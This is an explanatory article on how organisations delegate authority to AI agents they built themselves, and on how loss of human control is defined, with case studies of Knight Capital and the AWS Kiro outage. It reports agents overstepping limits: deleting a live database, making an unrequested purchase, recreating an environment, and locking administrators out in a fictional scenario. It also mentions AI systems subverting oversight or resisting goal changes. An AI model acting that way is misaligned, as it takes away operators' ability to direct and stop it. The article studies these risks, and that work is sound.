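# Loss of human control when organisations give authority to AI tools they built themselves

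## Background: AI agents, permissions and tools an organisation builds for itself

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies, governments and AI developers increasingly build such agents for their own work. Some also give these agents operational authority, which is the standing power to take actions with real effects without a person approving each one. AI safety researchers ask when this arrangement turns into a loss of control, meaning roughly that people can no longer direct, stop or correct the system. The answer depends largely on what the agent can access, whose approval it needs before it acts, and who built it.

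### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. On its own, a model cannot change anything outside the conversation. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests and feeds back the results. According to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an agent observes its environment, makes a plan, executes the plan through tools, and repeats these steps until it determines that it has reached its goal. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment system. With the older "co-pilot" style of AI, the system answers a person's prompts, while the person guides the work and checks the final decision.

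Suppose a telephone company's billing system starts charging some customers twice. An engineer tells an agent, in one sentence, to find the cause and fix it. The wrapping program sends the model that sentence, a list of the available tools and any standing instructions from the company. The model replies with a request in a fixed text format, such as a request to search the billing log for duplicate charges. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The duplicates all follow a dropped connection to the bank. The model then requests the source code that handles dropped connections, and finds that the code sends a second charge without checking whether the first went through. It writes a correction, runs the company's tests on a copy of the system, revises the correction when one test fails, and runs the tests again. This may go on for dozens of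 rounds before the model reports that it has finished, and the engineer need not type anything after the first sentence.

### Where permissions and approval come in

So far the agent has only read files and worked on a copy. Customers will notice the effects of the two remaining steps, which are installing the corrected code in the live system (which engineers call production) and refunding the people who paid twice.

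Permissions are technical authorisations that determine which actions a tool can carry out. They work through credentials, which are the passwords, keys or digital tokens that one computer system uses to recognise another. If the agent's credential for the billing database is read-only, the database will reject any attempt to alter an invoice, whatever the model writes. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids refunds is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. The wrapping program usually handles human approval. It holds a request, shows it to the engineer and proceeds only if the engineer approves.

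An agent can therefore hold a credential for issuing refunds and still have no operational authority to issue them, because a person must approve each one. If the company removes the approval step, the agent gains that authority without a new credential. The company can also cap the amount. It might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 alone and send larger ones to a supervisor, as it would with a new clerk.

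Many firms allow much less than that. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, reported in *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) that every wholesale firm it surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to look-up access. An agent with that access could diagnose the double charge but not act on it.

Credential systems predate AI agents, and agents fit them awkwardly. Sharma explained in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* (2026) that employees have named accounts, applications have registered service credentials, and administrators grant access by role and can audit or revoke it. An agent may act on an employee's behalf across several systems, often without a stable identity of its own. If a billing agent uses an engineer's login to make a repair, it can do everything the engineer can do, which is probably far more than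 the repair needs, and the log will show the engineer's name. Sharma also wrote that few enterprises can say how many AI agents have access to their financial systems. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and Sharma is a managing partner at EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on such matters.

### Levels of authority

The same agent, with the same model and the same credentials, can work under quite different terms. Four levels cover most of the range.

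| Level | What happens to the corrected billing code | If the engineer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The tool suggests | The agent displays the correction and the engineer installs it | The old code stays |
| It acts after approval | The agent prepares the release, waits for a yes, then installs it | The old code stays |
| It acts unless stopped | The agent announces the release and installs it an hour later unless the engineer cancels | The new code goes live |
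| It acts and reports later | The agent installs the code and lists the change in a daily summary | The new code is already live |

The biggest difference in the table is between the second and third arrangements. An engineer's inattention delays the agent's actions under the first two arrangements but lets them go ahead under the last two.

Scales like this go back decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies an organisation's internally built agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation that carmakers use are a similar scale. For AI agents, the framework uses a five-level version from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator,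 consultant, approver and observer.

Feng and colleagues compare five user roles with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms along the way. A collaborator edits a shared plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval, and an observer can only watch.

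Their main claim is that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it does not simply follow from how capable the agent is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. By this definition, an agent that can only do arithmetic but runs unattended all day has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

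There is more agreement on the idea than on the terms for it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also lists a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues. In that scale the "consultant" is the AI, which takes part only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a human consulted by an agent that leads. A company policy that permits "consultant-level" agents could mean either.

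An organisation rarely picks one level for everything. A former head of generative AI at Truist Bank, interviewed for *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), described running some systems with a person in the loop and others without, depending on the risk. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* proposes sorting decisions by ambiguity as well as risk. The telephone company might let its agent read logs freely, require approval before any release to production, and allow small refunds with a report at the end of the day.

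### Three senses of "self-built"

When an organisation says that it built its own AI tool, it may mean that it trained the model. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and use them for their own work, a practice known as internal deployment. Such a company holds the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. It can retrain the model if it dislikes the result. Other firms fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. Executives at the software company SAP and the bank Capital One told Ransbotham and colleagues that their companies do this.

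An organisation may also build its own tool by assembling an agent around a model it bought. ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, built its own platform for making agents. SAP built a hub that connects its business applications to several outside language models and puts the security, privacy and compliance checks in one place. A firm in this position writes the instructions, chooses the tools, issues the credentials and keeps the logs. It generally cannot see how the vendor trained the model, and the model may change while the firm is using it. Ransbotham and colleagues learned that updates arrive every couple of months at the oil company Chevron.

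In the newest sense of a tool that an organisation "built itself", an AI wrote most of the code. An employee describes a program for matching payments to invoices, and a coding agent writes it. The finished program may contain no AI, or it may itself be an agent. Organisations have begun to build software this way instead of buying it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it internally with agentic coding tools. Quite possibly nobody at the organisation has read the code of such a program, although all of it is available to them.

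A tool can be self-built in more than one of these ways. For example, the billing agent might run on a bought model and call a refund program that a coding agent wrote.

Building in-house gives an organisation more direct control over the tool in some respects. If the billing agent starts issuing odd refunds, the team that made it can read its instructions and logs, withdraw a credential and change the approval rule the same afternoon, without going through a supplier. When a company buys a product instead, the vendor tests it before selling it, the customer examines it before paying, and the two agree in a contract who is responsible for faults. With a self-built tool, one organisation may be the builder, the user and the safety reviewer, and in a small firm the same few people may fill all three roles. Outsiders see little of such a tool, because researchers have no product to test, there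 are no customers to compare notes, and the company may have no reason to publish anything. The company itself may not know about all its agents, since employees often set them up within their own departments without anyone tracking them centrally, as Sharma observed.

### How many organisations let AI make decisions

The most quoted figures come from a spring 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. Ransbotham and colleagues analysed answers from 2,102 people in 116 countries. Ten per cent agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, and 35% expected them to have it in three years. Fourteen per cent agreed that AI systems worked independently of humans, and 39% expected them to do so in three years. Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on adopting AI, sponsored the research, and three of the five authors work there.

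BCG later wrote that 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI, but the original chart counts respondents who agreed with a statement, which is a looser measure. The report itself describes AI's decision-making authority as growing by 250%, but that figure is the growth in the share of respondents who agree, from 10% to a forecast 35%.

Newer figures are higher. On 3 December 2026, EY announced its first "Trust in Agentic AI" survey, conducted with the research company Oxford Economics, in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). Among 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of the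 organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

The two surveys do not establish a fourfold rise from 10% to 41% in a year and a half, because they asked different people different questions, and "make or approve" is broader than "have decision-making authority". The word "initiate" also leaves unclear whether a person must agree before the money moves, which is the difference between permission and operational authority. A separate EY poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers comes closer to measuring this, but it covered only listed American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the 91% whose firms used agentic AI, 85% said that some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement.

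IBM, which sells AI software, and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June 2026. Of these, 48% said agents act across workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), but the respondents' jobs involve running AI programmes, so they may not be typical. Tinkoff and colleagues found that in McKinsey's own survey, the share of respondents who said they were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

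There are also signs of caution. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed organisations that deploy autonomous agents about changes to production systems, the step that the telephone company's engineer had to approve. In August 2026, 56% either allowed some of these changes after automated tests alone, with no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, so some of the drop probably reflects differences in who answered. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes research on 1,100 developers and other technology workers, published in June by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year, but most of their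 organisations still limited what the agents could do alone.

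## What it means to have control, to delegate it and to lose it

A telephone company that lets an AI agent issue refunds has given away some decisions. Whether it has also lost control depends on how control is defined, and most writers on the subject don't define it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also be things that would not happen anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery.

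The definition concerns what people can get done, whoever does the work. The telephone company controls its refunds if customers who paid twice reliably get their money back and customers who paid once do not, whether a clerk or an agent issues the refunds.

Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets the goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach them. Here the company is the entity, and its system includes the agent, the billing database, the connection to the bank and the staff. An entity can contain smaller entities with their own goals, such as departments and employees. An AI also counts as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious.

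### Four conditions for being in control

An entity in control must be able to set goals and to change them later. A deadlocked board sets no goals, and a firm that overrates its tools sets goals it cannot reach. Chin and colleagues cite the chip maker AMD, which expected Anthropic's Claude to be a better programmer than it was. Other organisations cannot drop a goal that has stopped making sense. For example, the telephone company might tell its agent to clear every refund claim by Friday, then learn on Wednesday that fraudsters filed half of them. If nobody has the authority to change the instruction, the company will still pay the fraudulent claims by Friday.

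The entity's system also needs a working control loop, in which it senses conditions, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to check, among other things, what the intervention did. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines, animals and organisations that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Any step in the loop can fail. Sensing fails when a bus company plans its routes from data in its timetable app and overlooks elderly passengers who do not use the app. The decision was at fault when NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because engineers had correctly identified the danger that cold would make its rubber seals fail. The shuttle exploded. Intervention can fail by coming late, as when a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but the patient waits too long for it.

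A sound control loop still fails if the system is too weak or too slow for its surroundings. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety, which holds that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that cannot warm a room during a blizzard lacks the necessary variety, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. An organisation can also receive more work than it can handle. An office that easily answers one freedom-of-information request may miss its legal deadline when a thousand arrive together.

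Finally, the goals of the parts must agree with the goals of the whole, at least where they overlap. A delivery company has a problem if a driver wants to keep the parcels, but not if the driver wants to learn the guitar. Two managers who both serve the company can still undo each other's work if one dismisses staff to cut costs while the other hires to raise output. Badly chosen targets also create conflicts with the company's goals. The bank Wells Fargo was accused of pushing employees so hard to sell each customer more accounts that they set up fake ones. An AI example is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave discounts that the airline's policy did not allow.

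Capacity and agreement often conflict. Rules that stop an agent from misbehaving also limit how it can respond to unforeseen problems, while wide discretion gives it more ways to go wrong. Chin and colleagues connect this conflict with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, in which an organisation has to give up control over details to keep control over results. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of experts may prevent them from solving the problem.

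### Losing control when no machine gains it

All of these failures can happen without an opponent. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, an AI can make people lose control merely by disrupting what they were doing, even if it doesn't take control itself. They cite courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A journal's editors want to publish sound research, and they have enough reviewers for the usual number of papers. When the fakes multiply, the reviewers fall behind and the editors can no longer reliably tell good papers from bad. No AI system runs the journal, and an off switch would not help the editors because other people own the tools that produce the fakes.

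AI can also reduce an organisation's capacity from within. Employees who leave a task to an AI for long enough may lose the skill to check its work, and a firm may dismiss people because it wrongly believes AI can replace them. Accidents can also reduce capacity. For example, Chin and colleagues attribute an outage at Amazon's cloud business to AI agents working on its code.

### Where delegation ends

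A manager who delegates stops making certain decisions but can still notice when the work goes wrong, stop it, undo or repair the damage, and give the work to someone else. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers, but it can see which parcels arrive, call a driver back, send a replacement truck and hire a different driver. If it could do none of this, it would have lost control of the deliveries rather than delegated it.

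An aircraft's autopilot normally passes this test. The pilots choose the altitude and heading, watch the instruments, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. But delegation requires that pilots be able to take over in practice, as well as having the authority to do so. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an accident that Chin and colleagues cite as a failure of sensing. The autopilot disconnected, which gave the crew full authority over the aircraft, but they misjudged its condition, and it stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

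An agent that always obeys can also fail the test. Suppose the telephone company's agent follows every instruction and stops as soon as anyone tells it to. A fault in the billing log marks 30,000 customers as owed $40 each, and the agent pays them all in 90 seconds, a total of $1.2 million. The stop button works the whole time, but a supervisor only notices the error after ten minutes, when the payments have already been made.

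The damage in such a case is roughly the rate at which the agent causes it multiplied by the time people need to notice and intervene. If the company had capped the agent at 100 refunds an hour, it would have made about 17 wrong payments in the same ten minutes, worth less than $700 in total. The cap gives the supervisor a real chance to stop the agent, without changing the model or how well it obeys instructions. The company also loses less if it can recover the money, for example by adding it to the next month's bills.

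#### Knight Capital, 2012

Something close to this happened to Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, which used no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving each one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what went wrong in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

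Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it.

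In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Between about 8.01 that morning and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The firm's monitoring program depended on somebody watching the screen, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

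Stopping the router was even harder. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight could not simply reverse the trades, because it had made them with other firms at real prices.

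For those 45 minutes Knight had lost control of its trading, although the software did not resist anyone. The cause was a mistake similar to one in October 2011, when a Knight trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault, but the SEC found that the firm had not broadly considered whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC's rules already required an automatic cut-off at a preset limit, which could have kept the router's errors within bounds the firm had chosen.

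### Four definitions and the events they cover

Knight's router was not AI, so its failure falls outside the definitions of loss of control that policymakers now use. If an AI agent had done the same thing, the failure would count as loss of control under some of those definitions but not others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*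 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which meets its definition of loss of control.

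The bill sets the lowest bar for severity. It mentions harm only in its last item, which covers unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity". The first item covers any AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English after a user asked for French would qualify. However, the last item begins with "otherwise", which a court might take to mean that the earlier items also require some harm. Somani and colleagues require at least the potential for catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on particularly severe scenarios, which some experts think could extend to human extinction.

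The EU definition sets no explicit minimum severity, but the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, a category for risks with a significant effect on the European market. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes from this that the drafters probably did not mean to include small mishaps.

Bengio and colleagues' definition is the only one of the four that depends on whether people can regain control. The previous year's edition of their report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was difficult but possible. The 2026 wording includes such cases. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the difference between difficult and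 impossible recovery affects how governments should prepare, because if recovery would be impossible, they must invest beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack.

Bengio and colleagues discuss resistance in the form of systems that use sophisticated capabilities to undermine oversight. The EU Code lists a system's resistance to having its goals changed as one possible source of the risk, alongside others such as deception and misalignment (a system's tendency to pursue ends that its developers or users did not intend). The U.S. Senate bill includes subverting oversight or shutdown as one of its seven items, and the RAND definition does not mention it.

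The table applies the wording to four events. The first happened in 2025. Stix and colleagues discuss it together with a similar case, in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The last event comes from a fictional scenario that they also describe.

| Event | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code | Somani and colleagues | U.S. Senate bill |
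|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a live database after its user told it to change nothing | No | Yes if read literally, but probably not intended | Doubtful, since the damage was limited | Yes |
| An obedient agent pays wrong refunds too fast for anyone to stop it | No | Arguable | Doubtful | Only if it went beyond its intended scope |
| Managers stop checking an agent that never resists them | No | Arguable, if they can no longer direct it reliably | Only if the results could be catastrophic | No, as long as the agent keeps to its rules and scope |
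| An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can therefore easily agree on whether a disaster counts as loss of control, but will struggle to agree about the events an ordinary company is likely to face. The claim that loss of control "has already happened" may be true under the Senate bill's definition and false under the international report's, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

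The two legal texts would also not cover most such companies. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The U.S. Senate bill would place duties on developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It would forbid them to deploy such a system without joining a federal testing programme. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a developer's in-house use of its own model would not count, but the developer would still have to take part in the programme.

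### Active and passive loss of control

The third event in the table is an example of passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. Barrett and colleagues summarise this distinction from the international report. For example, loss of control is active if a company's agent alters its own logs to hide a forbidden payment, and passive if the logs are accurate but the company's managers have not opened them for a year.

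Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and cover some of the passive kind elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. They say active loss of control requires that a system can undermine control, that it tends to use that capability, and that people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An organisation that buys its model can do little about the first two requirements but has much more say over the third, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and which permissions it has.

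Knight Capital does not fit either category well. The router did not undermine anyone's oversight in the sense used here, and although staff ignored the emails, they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to regain control. The agent that pays refunds too fast is a similar case, because it also malfunctions faster than the people in charge can stop it. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that handles such cases better. They model an organisation as a set of controllers and the processes they control, and look for ways the whole system can leave its safe limits even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to. An organisation that prepared only for agents that undermine oversight and managers who neglect it could miss this kind of failure.

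### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly the event affects them. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI from doing more and by halting what it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

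The lowest degree, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, such as the deleted database and the unwanted purchase. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this group. The other four are strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

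Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees, partly so that officials do not raise the alarm whenever a chatbot does something it should not. They set the lower boundary at $1.4 billion of damage. A 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

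The distinction between a nuisance and a disaster is useful, but there is little evidence for that boundary. Stix and colleagues infer it from 12 scenarios, none of which falls below it. However, people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose disasters, so the lack of milder scenarios may reflect what they found worth writing about. Stix and colleagues also use the same estimate of economic damage to place each scenario on both axes, so a severe event that ended quickly would look the same as a milder one that lasted longer.

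Knight Capital illustrates both problems. If an AI had caused its loss of more than $460 million, the event would count as a deviation. Yet the same American assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and by that standard the loss would be a national event. The loss was also major for Knight itself, which had serious capital problems afterwards and had combined with another trading company by July 2013.

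Stix and colleagues accept that small incidents can be early warnings of larger ones. They also call loss of control a creeping problem, since people may be unable to tell when it began. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" in which a single fault or misaligned system could cause a loss of control.

### Whether anyone had control in the first place

Some writers deny that there was ever any control to lose. Chin and colleagues attribute this view to Lee (2021) and discuss a broader version by Watson and Brezovec (2025). Watson and Brezovec compare political systems to turbulent ecologies. They argue that outsiders can disturb such a system but cannot command it, and that the belief that anyone controls it is a fantasy. The same doubt could be raised about large companies, since no chief executive directs 50,000 employees as a driver directs a car. Adding AI agents might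 therefore seem to change little.

Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is largely about the meaning of "control". Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of giving it orders. Chin and colleagues count this as control, as when a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for meeting a target. They agree that nobody has absolute control. But some organisations can steer towards their goals and others cannot, and people need a term for that difference to describe what AI might take away.

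Control also depends on whose goals are considered, and at what level. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, *f(g, s)*, which gives "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it. The same organisation can get "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even if the second is a step towards the first. They illustrate this with the sinking of the Titanic, in which the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America. Similarly, an engineer may not know why the refund agent chose a particular customer, while the finance director, who sees that the monthly totals match the bank's records, still controls what the company pays out.

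This answers the claim that control never existed anywhere, but it has two drawbacks. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means, so a company whose refunds are 90% correct could regain control on paper by lowering its target from 99% to 90%. Their definition is also so broad that, as they acknowledge, people have been losing control in this sense for a very long time.

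The objection still partly holds for the newest kind of self-built tool. If a coding agent wrote the refund program and nobody at the company ever read the code, the company never had control over how the program works, so an investigator would not find a day on which it lost that control. The company may still control the results by checking payments against bank records and keeping a person ready to take over.

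## Misuse by people and loss of control to the tool

Suppose a clerk at the telephone company gets the refund agent to send $50 a day to a friend who is owed nothing. This is misuse, because a person intends the harm and uses the tool to do it. In loss of control, no person with authority over the tool intends what it does, or nobody can stop it. The agent that paid 30,000 customers because of a faulty log is an example, since nobody at the company wanted the payments and nobody stopped them in time.

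Two other kinds of harm don't fit well under either misuse or loss of control, and the first is an ordinary mistake. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and refunds $41 instead of $14, and an accountant notices and gets the money back. "Mistake" is a better term for this than "loss of control", because the staff could still direct, stop and correct the agent. A literal reading of "loss of control" would include the payment because nobody intended it, but it would also include every other slip.

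The other is structural risk, which is harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from a single bad actor or faulty system. Suppose every telephone company replaces its complaints staff with AI agents because its rivals have done so and cut their prices. Customers may then find that no person at any company can overrule a wrong bill, even though each agent works as designed and no company wanted this result.

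### How the main classifications draw the lines

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective for situations where changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared these to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Some historians think its interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

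Their more recent example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The engineers wanted nobody hurt, but the crash was partly the result of a decision they made under pressure from their employer and the market.

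*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four categories of risk and their causes: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). It thus separates unintended harm that comes from problems in the organisation building or running the AI from unintended harm that comes from the AI's own goals.

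Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by accountability, using yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. A risk for which no single group is primarily accountable is classed as "diffusion of responsibility". Otherwise, the remaining questions are whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. "Willful indifference" covers creators who foresee harm and accept it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. The other classifications have no separate category for this, although it is probably more common than malice.

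Questions about a tool's creators suit an organisation that builds its own tool, because it is both creator and user. They work less well when somebody else misuses the tool. A criminal's misuse of a laboratory's prototype could count as "bigger than expected", because the laboratory expected little impact and meant no harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI does not know that it will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues,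 2025) illustrates misalignment with an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. An AI knows about a factor if the factor is present in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. This holds even if the AI cannot put the factor into words and researchers can detect it only by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The AI does not know about facts that exist only in its surroundings. If it jokes about death with a user because nobody has told it the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake. A developer can therefore look for misalignment by examining the model alone, but has to study how people deploy the model to find the other three risks.

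Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary faults such as invented facts and buggy code.

| Classification | Harm that people intend | Harm that nobody intends, from a system or its operators | Harm from incentives and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
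| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organisational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization; state weaponization | Bigger than expected; worse than expected; willful indifference (foreseen, but not the aim) | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks |

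The classifications agree fairly well about deliberate harm but divide the middle column differently. Only Bengio and colleagues name loss of control as a category. Shah and colleagues leave it out on purpose, because they group risks by features such as who has bad intent, and they regard loss of control as a domain in which harm occurs, like cyberattacks. They place active loss of control under misalignment and humanity's gradual loss of control under structural risks. Misuse and loss of control can overlap because misuse is a cause of harm, while loss of control is a condition with several possible causes, including misuse.

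### The Kiro outage

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how hard it can be to apply these categories to a self-built tool, in this case Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026), the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Several employees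 also described an incident with another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), that the cause was misconfigured access controls, which it called user error. It said that only one service had failed, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the failure. In statements that The Decoder also quoted, Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless a user changes the setting, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

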